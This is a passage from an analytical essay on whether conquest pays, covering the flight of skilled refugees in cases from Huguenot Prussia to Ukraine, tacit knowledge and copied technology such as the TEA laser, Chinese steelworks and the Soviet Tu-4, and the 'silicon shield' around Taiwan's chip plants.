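Brooks's test was the conqueror's strength relative to its rivals. Skilled refugees matter more under this test because the country they leave loses them and a rival may gain them. European émigrés, including Hans Bethe, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, made key contributions to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (2014) that patenting by American inventors rose 31 percent in the fields of émigré chemists, relative to the fields of other German chemists. The increase lasted into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). The émigrés seem to have caused it mainly by drawing new researchers into their fields. Some of those researchers would probably have invented something else otherwise, so total American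 invention may have risen by less than the comparison suggests.

The group was small. Joint Data Center's *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* gives about 2,400 academics among some 133,000 German Jewish émigrés by 1944. (Becker and colleagues' lower count leaves out Austria.)

In an older case, Brandenburg-Prussia gained for more than a century from taking in Huguenot refugees. In 1685 Louis XIV of France outlawed the Huguenots' Protestant faith. He expected only debtors and people without property or skills to leave, and threatened those who tried with slavery, life imprisonment or death. About 200,000 fled anyway. Three weeks after the decree, Frederick William of Brandenburg-Prussia invited them to settle. His agents met refugees in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Cologne and paid for their journey. He offered them abandoned houses, loans to set up workshops and fifteen years free of most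 taxes. Within months he was turning away Huguenots without skills. Between 16,000 and 20,000 came, and by the early eighteenth century they made up as much as a fifth of Berlin's population.

Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, matched immigration lists from 1700 with a Prussian survey of 750 textile workshops in 1802. For each additional percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population in 1700, its workshops produced about 1.5 percent more in 1802 from the same amount of labor, looms and materials. Towns known for cloth before the Huguenots came were not more productive in 1802. Workshops further from a Huguenot settlement produced less.

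The Huguenots may have chosen towns that were already likely to prosper, so Hornung also used each town's population losses in the Thirty Years' War to predict where they settled, because officials tended to send refugees to towns with empty houses. Using these losses roughly doubled the estimated effect. However, as Hornung acknowledges, they predict settlement only weakly, so the doubled estimate is less reliable than the first.

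The gain was also slow. Many of the early Huguenot workshops failed when their subsidies ended, since few Prussians could afford silk and other luxuries. Frederick William's contracts often required the owners to train local apprentices, who seem to have preserved the skills. The study measures Prussia's gain, which is not a good measure of France's loss because France kept most of its textile workers and had a much larger economy.

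### East Germany, Cuba and Iran

The Huguenots escaped seventeenth-century France, which tried to hold them but could not watch its whole border. East Germany's communist government, installed by the Soviet occupiers, was able to close the long border with West Germany in 1952, but people could still take a train to West Berlin and fly out from there. About 2.7 million people, or roughly one East German in seven, left between 1949 and August 1961, and about half were under 25. Between 1954 and 1960 the country lost more than 15,000 engineers and technicians and about as many teachers. Conditions for leaving were nearly ideal because West Germany treated the emigrants as citizens, shared their language and had jobs for them.

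In August 1961 East Germany built the Berlin Wall. Departures fell from about 200,000 in 1960 to a small fraction of that, and the Wall stood for 28 years. This strongly supports Brooks's caution, but closing the border was expensive. East Germany had to fortify hundreds of miles of its own frontier and keep tens of thousands of guards there, which counts as a cost of holding the territory and so reduces the gains from conquest. It had also been losing people for twelve years before it built the Wall.

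About 250,000 people left Cuba between the revolution of January 1959 and October 1962, when the missile crisis stopped regular flights to the United States. They were mostly from the upper and middle classes, and included about half of the country's roughly 6,000 doctors. The loss hurt hospitals badly at first, but Cuba trained so many new doctors that within two decades it had many more than before. A state that controls its universities can replace a profession, at least one with an established course of training, if it is willing to wait and to pay for it.

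In Iran, the Islamic Republic closed the universities in 1980 to purge them of its opponents. When they reopened, the number of university teachers had fallen from about 16,000 to about 9,000. The government had dismissed many of the missing 7,000, and some of them stayed in the country without academic work. Tens of thousands of Iranian students were already in the United States at the time of the revolution, and many never returned. A government cannot keep skilled people by closing the border if they are already abroad, as many of a rich country's most skilled people always are.

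### Hong Kong and Afghanistan

Hong Kong, Rosecrance's own model of a virtual state, is closer than any of these to the modern economies he had in mind. China imposed a national security law there in June 2020 and arrested many opposition leaders. From January 2021 the United Kingdom offered visas leading to citizenship to people with British National (Overseas) status, which many residents had from colonial times. More than 150,000 had arrived by the end of 2024. Surveys found that most of them had a university degree but many were working in jobs below their qualifications. Others went to Canada, Australia and Taiwan.

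The Hong Kong government let them leave and created new visas for graduates of leading universities and for high earners. By the end of 2024, these and similar schemes had brought in about 180,000 people, including families, most of them from mainland China. The numbers of arrivals and departures are similar, which suggests that the government could manage the loss of people, though the newcomers may not be able to do the work of the nurses and teachers who left. Managing the loss would have been harder without mainland China's very large supply of graduates.

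When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, foreign governments flew out more than 120,000 people in about two weeks. The places went mainly to foreigners and to Afghans who had worked with them, so having the right papers mattered more than skill. The Taliban noticed the loss of skilled people within days. On 24 August their spokesman said Afghans should no longer go to the airport and asked the United States to stop encouraging doctors and engineers to leave. In December 2022 the Taliban banned women from universities, which drove out more educated families and stopped women from training to replace those who had left. Afghanistan's output fell by about a fifth in 2021, but foreign donors also cut off most of their aid and froze the central bank's reserves, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to people leaving.

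### Ukraine and Russia since 2022

The war in Ukraine has caused the largest flight of refugees in Europe since the Second World War. The United Nations refugee agency counted a little under 6 million refugees from Ukraine in late 2025. In its surveys from 2022, nearly half of the adults surveyed had a university degree, a larger share than in Ukraine as a whole. Most refugees were women and children, because Ukraine needed soldiers and workers and barred men aged 18 to 60 from leaving when the invasion began. In August 2025 it allowed men up to the age of 22 to leave.

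Most of these people left territory that Russia has never held. Their departure lowered the value of land that Russia might take later, but it also weakened the country that was resisting. Skilled flight before an invader arrives therefore has a mixed effect on deterrence, because it makes conquest less rewarding but also easier.

Researchers who surveyed about 2,500 Ukrainian scientists in the autumn of 2022 estimated that nearly a fifth had left the country, and that those who left were among the most active researchers. Many who stayed had less time for research, and bombing and power cuts had damaged laboratories or interrupted experiments.

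Nobody has a reliable count of who left the occupied regions and who stayed, because Russia does not let independent researchers work there, but figures from individual institutions give some idea. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which Russian troops seized in March 2022, had about 11,000 staff before the war. In early 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that about 4,500 were working there for the new Russian operator. Some of the others had fled to Ukrainian-controlled territory, and some had refused to sign Russian contracts. The plant has produced no electricity since September 2022, but shelling, damaged power lines and later the loss of its reservoir would have made it hard to run even with a full staff. The smaller workforce has been enough to keep the reactors safely shut down.

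University staff and students have sometimes moved together. After Russian-backed forces took Donetsk in 2014, its national university reopened in Vinnytsia, in central Ukraine, with part of its staff and students. The new authorities kept a university running in the old buildings with those who stayed. Each side ended up with part of the institution, much as the Dutch and Chinese halves of Nexperia each kept part of the company.

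Russia also lost skilled people. The network scientist Johannes Wachs followed very active programmers who in 2021 had listed a Russian location on GitHub, a website for sharing software. By November 2022, 11.1 percent of them listed another country, compared with 2.8 percent of programmers in similar countries nearby. Another 13.2 percent of the Russian group had hidden their location. Those who moved had been more active than those who stayed. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 information technology specialists, around a tenth of the total, had left, but that 80 percent of those who left still worked for Russian companies.

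Russia let these workers leave, but it also exempted many of them from the draft, gave them cheap mortgages and cut taxes on their employers. Some have since come back, often because they could not get residence permits or suitable work abroad. In 2023 the speaker of the Russian parliament claimed that 60 percent of those who had left the previous year had returned, but surveys of emigrants have found much lower rates of permanent return.

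The minister's 80 percent figure matters for the argument about conquest because a programmer can emigrate and go on earning money for a firm at home, so counting departures may greatly overstate the state's loss. An occupier could expect less of this loyalty, but it might get some, since people who leave often still need the income.

### When people can leave

How long people could still leave after an attack or takeover mattered more than advance warning. The United States said publicly for weeks that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but most refugees left only after the attack began. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 came as a surprise and took about two days, yet by most accounts more than half of Kuwait's citizens spent the occupation abroad. Many were already away on summer holiday, and Iraq let others cross into Saudi Arabia. The way out stayed open for eight years in Germany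 after the Nazis took power, for sixteen years in Berlin after the war, and for two weeks at Kabul airport after the Taliban took the city.

People who can leave still need a country that will take them. Jewish academics in Germany had a better chance of escaping than other Jews, largely because American and British universities wanted them. Refugees from East Germany and holders of British status in Hong Kong had a legal right to settle, and Prussia paid the Huguenots' travel costs. Host governments can decide in advance whom to admit. A promise to admit a threatened country's engineers would make its skills harder to capture, although it might also persuade some of them to leave before any attack.

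Some professions are easier to practise abroad than others. A mathematician or programmer can start again almost anywhere by showing strangers good work. A lawyer's knowledge is of little use under another legal system, and a doctor may need years to get a new licence. Languages, elderly parents and property also hold people back, so many may stay even if the border is open. An occupier would first lose the people whose skills are in demand everywhere, who are often the people it wants most.

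Fleeing an island is harder because people cannot leave by land. An invader that controls the airports and harbours can stop most of them from leaving, which East Germany needed a wall to do.

### When the ruler wants people gone

Most of the evidence comes from rulers who drove out their own people, and several were glad to see them leave. Cuba let its upper and middle classes go and took over the homes and businesses they left behind. The economist Albert Hirschman described leaving and protesting as alternatives for people unhappy with a state, so a government that lets its critics go may face fewer protests. In March 2025 President Putin ordered Ukrainians without Russian papers, including those in the occupied regions, to settle their legal status or leave by September.

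Emigration by opponents can benefit a conqueror if it reduces the cost of holding the territory enough. In the earlier account of gains from conquest, a rich economy yielded 35 a year after the 25 it cost to hold. If the most determined opponents emigrate and output falls by another 5 percent of the original 500, the conqueror, which takes 30 percent, collects 7.5 less. If the cost of holding the territory also falls from 25 to 15, its net gain rises from 35 to 37.5. On these numbers, the conqueror comes out ahead whenever losing 1 percent of the original output saves it more than 1.5 in guards, police and informers.

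The ruler's calculation can go wrong. In 1989 large numbers of East Germans left through Hungary, and seeing them go encouraged those who had stayed to demonstrate. Some people who leave have no quarrel with the government but see no future for their children. Their skills may also end up with a rival, as those of German physicists did.

A large conqueror with many graduates of its own is least at risk from the flight of skilled people, because it can replace them. Russia has sent teachers and officials to the occupied parts of Ukraine, where most people understand Russian, and graduates from mainland China have filled vacancies in Hong Kong. East Germany had no such supply of graduates, and Prussia had to invite weavers from France. Flight can protect a rich country from conquest only if the people who leave know something that the conqueror's own specialists do not.

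## Tacit knowledge, and technology taken without its experts

When specialists flee, their drawings, manuals and machines often stay behind, and a conqueror's own engineers can study them. How much they can learn depends on how much of the work the documents describe. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down or cannot write down. People usually learn it by practicing alongside someone who has it.

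The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. He started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* repeats his example of a face, which we can pick out from a million others although we usually cannot say how.

### Why some knowledge stays unwritten

Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has studied scientists at work since the 1970s, distinguished three reasons why people do not write down what they know.

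Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could put into words but has not. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". The holder may be keeping it secret, or may not realise what the learner needs to hear.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for keeping balance, r ∝ v² / α, where r is the radius of the curve the rider must steer, v is the speed and α is the angle at which the bicycle is tipping over. At twice the speed and the same angle, the curve must be four times as wide. Nobody can ride by calculating this, but Collins thinks a robot with faster reactions might.

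Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living or working there. According to Chicago Reference's account of Collins's book, cycling in traffic takes this knowledge as well as balance, because a cyclist has to know how other road users behave. Collins's own example is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. He sees no way to write such judgements down in the foreseeable future.

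*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins confuses a person's knowledge with the task. A typist's skill does not become less tacit because a machine can also type. This is a fair criticism of Collins's categories as a theory of knowledge, but they are still useful for analyzing conquest, because a conqueror only needs the task done. An occupier can obtain relational knowledge by asking the right questions, and can replace bodily skill by training its own workers or building a machine. To obtain collective knowledge, the occupier's people must join the community that has it, and the conquest may have scattered that community.

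### Building a laser from the literature

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful new gas laser it had kept secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at the seven British laboratories he found building one, and at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

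Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one that already had a laser, or had exchanged staff with it. The technique spread through twelve links, four of which involved somebody moving for a long period. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

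Collins explained a common cause of failure in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021). The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, but a circuit diagram does not show wire length. People who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor near the electrode, and they copied it, often without knowing why it mattered.

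Experts could also mislead people without meaning to. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British laboratory could not achieve that precision, and Collins thought it had lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

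Rival laboratories rarely refused a visit. Some answered every question but volunteered nothing, so the visitor left without the information he had not known to ask for. A captured engineer could do the same to an interrogator without lying. Collins added in his 1985 book *Changing Order* that nobody had built a working laser by learning from a "middle man" who had not built one himself.

The study is small, and Collins did not claim that building the laser from paper was impossible. By 1974 a much more detailed article with scale drawings and part numbers had appeared, although the first American team to use it began by telephoning its authors. Much of the missing knowledge was relational, and the point about the wire can be stated in one sentence once somebody has noticed it. Such gaps can still last a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) follows a Russian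 measurement of the quality factor of sapphire (roughly, how long a crystal goes on ringing after a blow). Western laboratories repeated the measurement only in 1999, about twenty years later, and Collins blamed missing know-how for at least part of the delay.

### Soviet machines in Chinese steelworks

*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows 304 steel plants in China for about forty years, with much more data than Collins had. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build huge industrial complexes, known as the 156 Projects. Each steel plant in the program was to copy a Soviet one and receive new Soviet machinery and about three years of training. Engineers would study mathematics, physics, chemistry and production planning, supervisors would learn quality control, and technicians would learn to run the machines.

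Fires, floods and railway accidents delayed the machinery, and Soviet experts waited for their translators to learn Chinese. Then the two governments fell out, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither and were still using old Chinese equipment.

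Three of the plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. The experts trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. Clark, a specialist on both countries' steel industries, saw all three plants in the early 1960s. Baotou's systematic quality control impressed him. At Tangshan, which had the same modern furnace, he found workers copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of steel. Taiyuan was using equipment of 1930s standard.

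The accidents had little to do with how promising a plant was, and the three groups had similar output, productivity and workforces beforehand. The economists could therefore attribute later differences to what each plant had received.

| Years after the transfer | Output with machines only, compared with plants that received nothing | Output with machines and training, compared with plants that received only machines |
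|---|---|---|
| 2 | no clear difference | 7.9 percent higher |
| 20 | no clear difference | 19.1 percent higher |
| 40 | no clear difference | 48.7 percent higher |

The plants that received only machines produced more than plants that received nothing, but their lead peaked at 12 percent after seven years and then shrank. Productivity followed much the same path as output in both comparisons.

The trained plants pulled ahead because they kept improving. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China could buy almost nothing from the West, they made more high-quality steel, developed new processes, and eventually replaced the Soviet machines with better ones. After China opened to trade, they relied less on Western equipment and exported more. Neighbouring firms that supplied them or bought from them also became more productive, which did not happen around plants that had received only machines.

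A conqueror who captures a steelworks without its engineers is in a similar position to the plants that received only machines. The conqueror can run the machines, and may do fairly well for some years. But the comparison is limited, because the Soviet teachers were willing, at least until 1960, and captured experts might not be. The study also cannot separate the value of the teaching from the value of having modern machines to practise on, because no plant received training without machines.

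### German technology after 1945

The Soviet Union had earlier taken machines from the same part of China. According to Giorcelli and Li, its army stripped Manchuria's Japanese-built factories after the war, and by 1946 steelmaking capacity there had fallen by 50 to 100 percent. The Soviet Union also dismantled factories in eastern Germany, and all four occupying powers searched the country for useful technology.

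In *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), the historian Douglas O'Reagan calls this "the largest-scale technology transfer program in history", as quoted in Physics Today's *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*. (A similar claim has been made for the 156 Projects.) Investigators copied patent applications, production data and scientific journals at factories and research institutes. They also questioned, hired and sometimes kidnapped hundreds of scientists and engineers, according to Woodslane's summary of the book. The best-known programme brought Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers to the United States, but O'Reagan's lecture *Stealing Nazi Science* treats it as a small part of the whole.

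Sources disagree about how much the Allies gained from this work. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), a discussion of O'Reagan's book, calls the haul "fairly limited". According to Warrior Maven's *Did Nazi Germany’s Technology Turn America into a Military Superpower*, the investigators learned that paper and microfilm were not enough without the scientists and engineers. The historian John Gimbel, writing in 1990, thought that an estimate from the time, 10 billion dollars for what the Americans and British took, was not far wrong. The disagreement may come partly from the difference between what the documents had cost the Germans and what the Allies could do with them.

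The American and Soviet rocket programmes took German experts as well as hardware. The Americans shipped home parts for about a hundred V-2 missiles and more than a hundred of the engineers. The Soviet Union, which had captured fewer of the leading figures, first put Germans to work beside its own engineers in Germany. In October 1946 it moved more than 2,000 German specialists to Soviet territory, mostly without asking them. The Soviet copy of the V-2 flew in 1948. Soviet engineers had needed the Germans as teachers for a few years, but they then kept them away from their most important designs and sent most of them home during the 1950s. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957.

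American troops held Jena, home of the optical firm Carl Zeiss, until July 1945, and took about 80 of the firm's managers and scientists west when they left. The Soviet Union then removed most of the machinery and several hundred more specialists. The group in the west started a new Zeiss at Oberkochen, in West Germany, which became one of the world's leading makers of lenses. The workers who remained in Jena rebuilt their plant, and it became one of East Germany's most important firms. A factory in Kiev used Zeiss tools and expertise to make a version of the firm's Contax camera, and went on making it for about forty years with few changes. As in the steelworks, the equipment was enough to make a decent copy, but the later models came from the firm's experienced staff.

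In an essay on the lessons of the period, O'Reagan argues that exchanging scientists is a way of exchanging know-how, and criticises recent American threats to cut student and scientific visas.

### The Soviet copy of the B-29

The Soviet Union copied one of the most complicated machines of the Second World War, the American B-29 bomber, without help from its designers. Three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and the Soviet government, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. In 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev, who had designed the Tu-2 in a prison bureau, to copy the aircraft within two years.

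Tupolev's engineers took one bomber apart, kept one whole for reference and flew the third. By the usual account, they measured and drew about 105,000 parts, and about 900 factories and institutes took part. Soviet mills did not make aluminium in American inch-based thicknesses, so the engineers had to recalculate the structure's strength for metric sheet. The copy, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947 and weighed only about 1 percent more than the original. Soviet factories built more than 800.

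This is strong evidence against the claim that technology without its experts is useless, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have done the same. Tupolev had been designing large metal bombers since the 1920s and was already working on a four-engined one. The Tu-4's engines came from a Soviet design bureau that had started with American engines built under licence in the 1930s. Soviet engineers had spent months at the Douglas company in California learning to build its DC-3 airliner. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* describes how the government used work contracts and technical assistance agreements to bring foreign know-how into industry during its First Five-Year Plan. One scheme alone recruited more than 5,000 North American specialists. The Soviet Union could do without Boeing's engineers partly because it had learned from other Americans in person.

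The copying also took time. The B-29 first flew in 1942 and went into combat in 1944, about five years before the Tu-4 was in service in large numbers. In 1951 Soviet-built jet fighters over Korea inflicted such heavy losses on B-29s that the Americans stopped using them in daylight, and by then the Tu-4 was out of date too. The Tu-4 still gave the Soviet Union its first aircraft able to carry an atomic bomb to the United States, though only on a one-way flight, and Tupolev's bureau used what it learned from the copy in the jet and turboprop bombers that followed.

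### Why fighters are harder to copy

In *Military Technology* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that it has become harder to narrow a military gap by copying, spying and reverse engineering (working out how to make a thing by taking it apart), as states such as Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Stalin's Soviet Union once did. They give the full version of the argument in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019).

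Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that poorer states no longer save time and money by using research that richer states have paid for. Many scholars of international relations believe that poorer states do have this "advantage of backwardness". Gilli and Gilli compare China with Germany, which built battleships comparable to Britain's new *Dreadnought* before the First World War. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, even though hackers had broken into American systems in 2007, 2009 and 2011, as The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) recounts from their article.

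Their explanation resembles the story of the laser wire, but with many such details instead of one. In War on the Rocks, they write that a tiny imperfection can make a whole aircraft fail or leave it visible to the enemy. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) gives the example that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. Stolen drawings show the finished part, but seldom the failed tests that led the designers to its shape.

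Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to Gilli and Gilli in *Correspondence* (2019), which also includes Gilli and Gilli's reply. In an earlier book, Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much armed forces must reorganise to use it. By that reasoning, cheap weapons that need little reorganisation can spread fast, even if stealth fighters spread slowly.

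Events since 2019 have weakened the argument as it applies to fighters. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22. Its early versions used Russian engines, but since about 2021 China has fitted its own. Outside analysts now put the number of J-20s built in the hundreds, far above the F-22's total of fewer than 200. China has also shown a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and in December 2024 it flew two new tailless designs. No outsider can say how well any of these aircraft would do against American ones. But China has at least partly overcome the engine problem, which Gilli and Gilli identified as one of the main obstacles.

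They make a stronger case about the time and resources required. China needed decades and a very large aviation industry, with its own generations of engineers, and it spent some of the time that espionage saved on finding out what the stolen files left out. A smaller state with the same files would probably have got much less from them.

### A lithography machine in Shenzhen

The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. Each costs about $250 million, and ASML says export controls have kept it from ever selling one to a customer in China.

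Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported in December that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said that it produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machine is about the size of a school bus. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The account rests on unnamed sources, and the Chinese authorities did not comment.

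The Shenzhen team had the opposite problem to the steelworkers of Tangshan. It had people who knew the technology but no complete machine. Former ASML engineers built the prototype, and the sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Many of the engineers were Chinese-born and recently retired. In 2019 China began offering semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. Some recruits worked under false names. The laboratory got parts from older ASML machines, bought second-hand, and from Japan.

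The prototype's biggest weakness is its optics. ASML's mirrors come from Zeiss, the firm that restarted at Oberkochen with the people from Jena, and each takes months to make. A Chinese institute has made a working substitute that still needs a lot of refinement. The project recruited ASML's engineers, but Reuters does not mention any from Zeiss. If the project has none, the prototype's unevenness is what Collins's laser study would lead one to expect, though scarce mirror-making equipment could also explain it.

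The laboratory is also trying to depend less on its recruits. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines while a camera at each desk films the work, and anyone who reassembles a part successfully gets a bonus. This is codification, which turns know-how into a form that others can store, copy and use without its original holder, and that a machine might also learn from. Two Chinese teams are working in parallel on the light source, according to Asia Times.

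ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and needed nearly two decades and billions of euros to reach commercial production in 2019. If Shenzhen produces chips by 2030, it will have taken about five years from its own prototype. The two periods are not quite comparable, because a machine that makes working chips is still far from one that a factory can run profitably. Still, a copier already knows which approach succeeded, and that saves years of doubt. China also got its experts by paying them, in peacetime. ASML restricts its EUV knowledge to selected employees and makes its staff sign confidentiality agreements, but these are difficult to enforce abroad.

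### Failure or delay

In these cases, only the British group that abandoned its laser failed for good. Most copiers with too few experts, or none, reached a working version later and at greater cost, and some then stopped improving. How much this matters to a conqueror depends on how long the technology stays useful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a captured technology earns 100 a year until something better replaces it. The conqueror can start production in one year with the experts' help, but without it needs five years and spends an extra 200 on mistakes.

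| Years until something better replaces it | Earned with the experts | Earned without them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | nothing, and the 200 is lost |
| 10 | 900 | 300 |
| 20 | 1,900 | 1,300 |

Without the experts, the conqueror loses about a third of its earnings from a technology that lasts twenty years, and all of them from one that lasts four. Steel and beer are closer to the twenty-year case, and the most advanced chips to the four-year case. Even the twenty-year case overstates the conqueror's earnings, because it assumes that production stays competitive for all twenty years, and the Chinese plants with machines alone had lost their whole lead by the end of that time.

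The five years are not fixed either. A conqueror with a strong industry of its own, as the Soviet Union had in aircraft, would need less time, and one without it might never start. A conqueror can also shorten the delay by keeping some of the experts for a few years, as the Soviet rocket engineers did. Even companies moving a difficult process to their own new plants rely on experienced staff. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, sent engineers from Taiwan to start up its plant in Arizona.

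Taking technology without its experts is therefore usually slower and more expensive, and fails mainly where the technology changes faster than the conqueror can learn it. The difficulty protects the most advanced industries better than ordinary ones, and deters a government that needs results within a few years more than one willing to wait decades. Even a late copy can be worth a great deal to a state that would otherwise have nothing comparable, as the Tu-4 was to Stalin.

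## Taiwan's chip plants as a hard case

Technologies that change fastest are the hardest to copy without their experts, and advanced chipmaking is a leading example. Much of it takes place in Taiwan at TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design. TSMC's plants depend on foreign suppliers and on the experience of their own staff, so if modern wealth is hard to seize anywhere, it should be hard to seize there. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force.

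### What a leading plant needs

A silicon wafer spends about three months in an advanced plant and goes through more than a thousand steps. Machines add thin layers of material, print patterns on them with light, and etch away what is not needed. The industry names each generation of the process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. According to the OECD, a plant needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to make chips of 5 nanometres and below.

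ASML's engineers have to service and update these machines regularly. Most of the other equipment comes from American and Japanese firms, and Japan supplies most of the light-sensitive chemicals. Customers such as Nvidia and Apple design the chips, mainly with American software. China can restrict exports of at least one important input, rare earths. TSMC has begun to look for equipment that uses less of them, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

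TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, most of them in Taiwan. Thousands of its engineers watch for small drifts in temperature, pressure or chemistry and correct them before they ruin wafers. Their skill affects the yield, the share of chips that work. If a chip has to survive 1,000 steps, even a small chance of ruin at each step can greatly reduce the yield.

| Chance that a chip survives one step | Chips that work at the end |
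|---|---|
| 99.99 percent | 90 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 37 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.004 percent |

Real plants are less fragile than this because chips can work despite some flaws. But the arithmetic is why a slightly worse crew can do much more damage in a chip plant than in a steelworks, which can scrap a tenth of its steel and sell the rest. The Chinese steel plants that received machines without training still produced a usable product, while a chip plant in the same position might produce almost nothing for a long time.

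### How much of the world's supply is in Taiwan

TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the market for making other companies' chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC had 5.4 percent (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These figures cover old and new kinds of chip but exclude chips that firms such as Intel make for themselves.

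The usual estimate is that Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips (Capital Brief, *ASML and TMSC will remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan*, 2024). That may now be too high, because Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). The market research firm TrendForce (2025), which counts a wider range of processes as advanced, put Taiwan's share of advanced capacity at 71 percent in 2021 and expected it to fall to 58 percent by 2030. It has since lowered that forecast to about 55 percent, according to SemiMedia. By any of these measures, the rest of the world could not quickly replace Taiwan's output.

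### The silicon shield

The idea that this dependence protects Taiwan became known as the "silicon shield" around 2000. Its supporters argue that an invasion would deprive China of chips its own industries need, and that other countries might defend the island because they would lose their supply too.

Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, accepts that the "silicon shield" idea has some logic but doubts that any country would go to war only for chips. Taiwan's position off the Chinese coast gives its friends other reasons to help. According to NOWnews' *台灣前線／楊光磊揭「矽盾」兩面刃*, Young said in an interview that TSMC dislikes the term because a shield is usually the first thing an attacker hits.

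Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made a different claim in 2022, telling CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because an invasion would leave its factories inoperable. Van Gerven's *TSMC chairman* quotes him as saying that the factories need a real-time connection with the outside world for chemicals, materials, spare parts and software diagnosis. DatacenterDynamics notes that he was describing the global supply chain, not just a refusal by TSMC to work for an invader. Brooks makes the same argument about captured factories.

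Liu had an obvious interest in saying so, but the list of inputs is accurate, and the claim is convincing for the newest chips. It is weaker for mature chips, for which TrendForce put Taiwan's share of world capacity at 53 percent in 2021. China already makes many of these chips, and some of its senior engineers trained at TSMC. An occupier with its own suppliers and staff could probably restart part of Taiwan's production of them. Liu did not claim that the plants would keep China away. He said that if war came, chips would probably not be the most important worry, according to Taipei Times (2022).

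### Switching off the machines

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan (South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). According to Bangkok Post, the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion and asked ASML about the danger, and the company assured officials that it could shut the machines down remotely.

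The companies have not publicly explained how this would work. A remote command might fail if the fighting cut Taiwan's communications. But the machines would probably not run for long without ASML's parts and engineers, so the switch would mainly make them stop sooner.

Engineers can learn from a disabled lithography machine by taking it apart, and the Chinese laboratory building a prototype has not had a complete machine to study this way. For a government that wants to learn the technology over ten years, having one might be worth more than a few months of production.

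### The "broken nest"

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed going further by threatening to destroy the plants. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China's army aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. They wanted a threat that did not depend on American willingness to fight a nuclear power.

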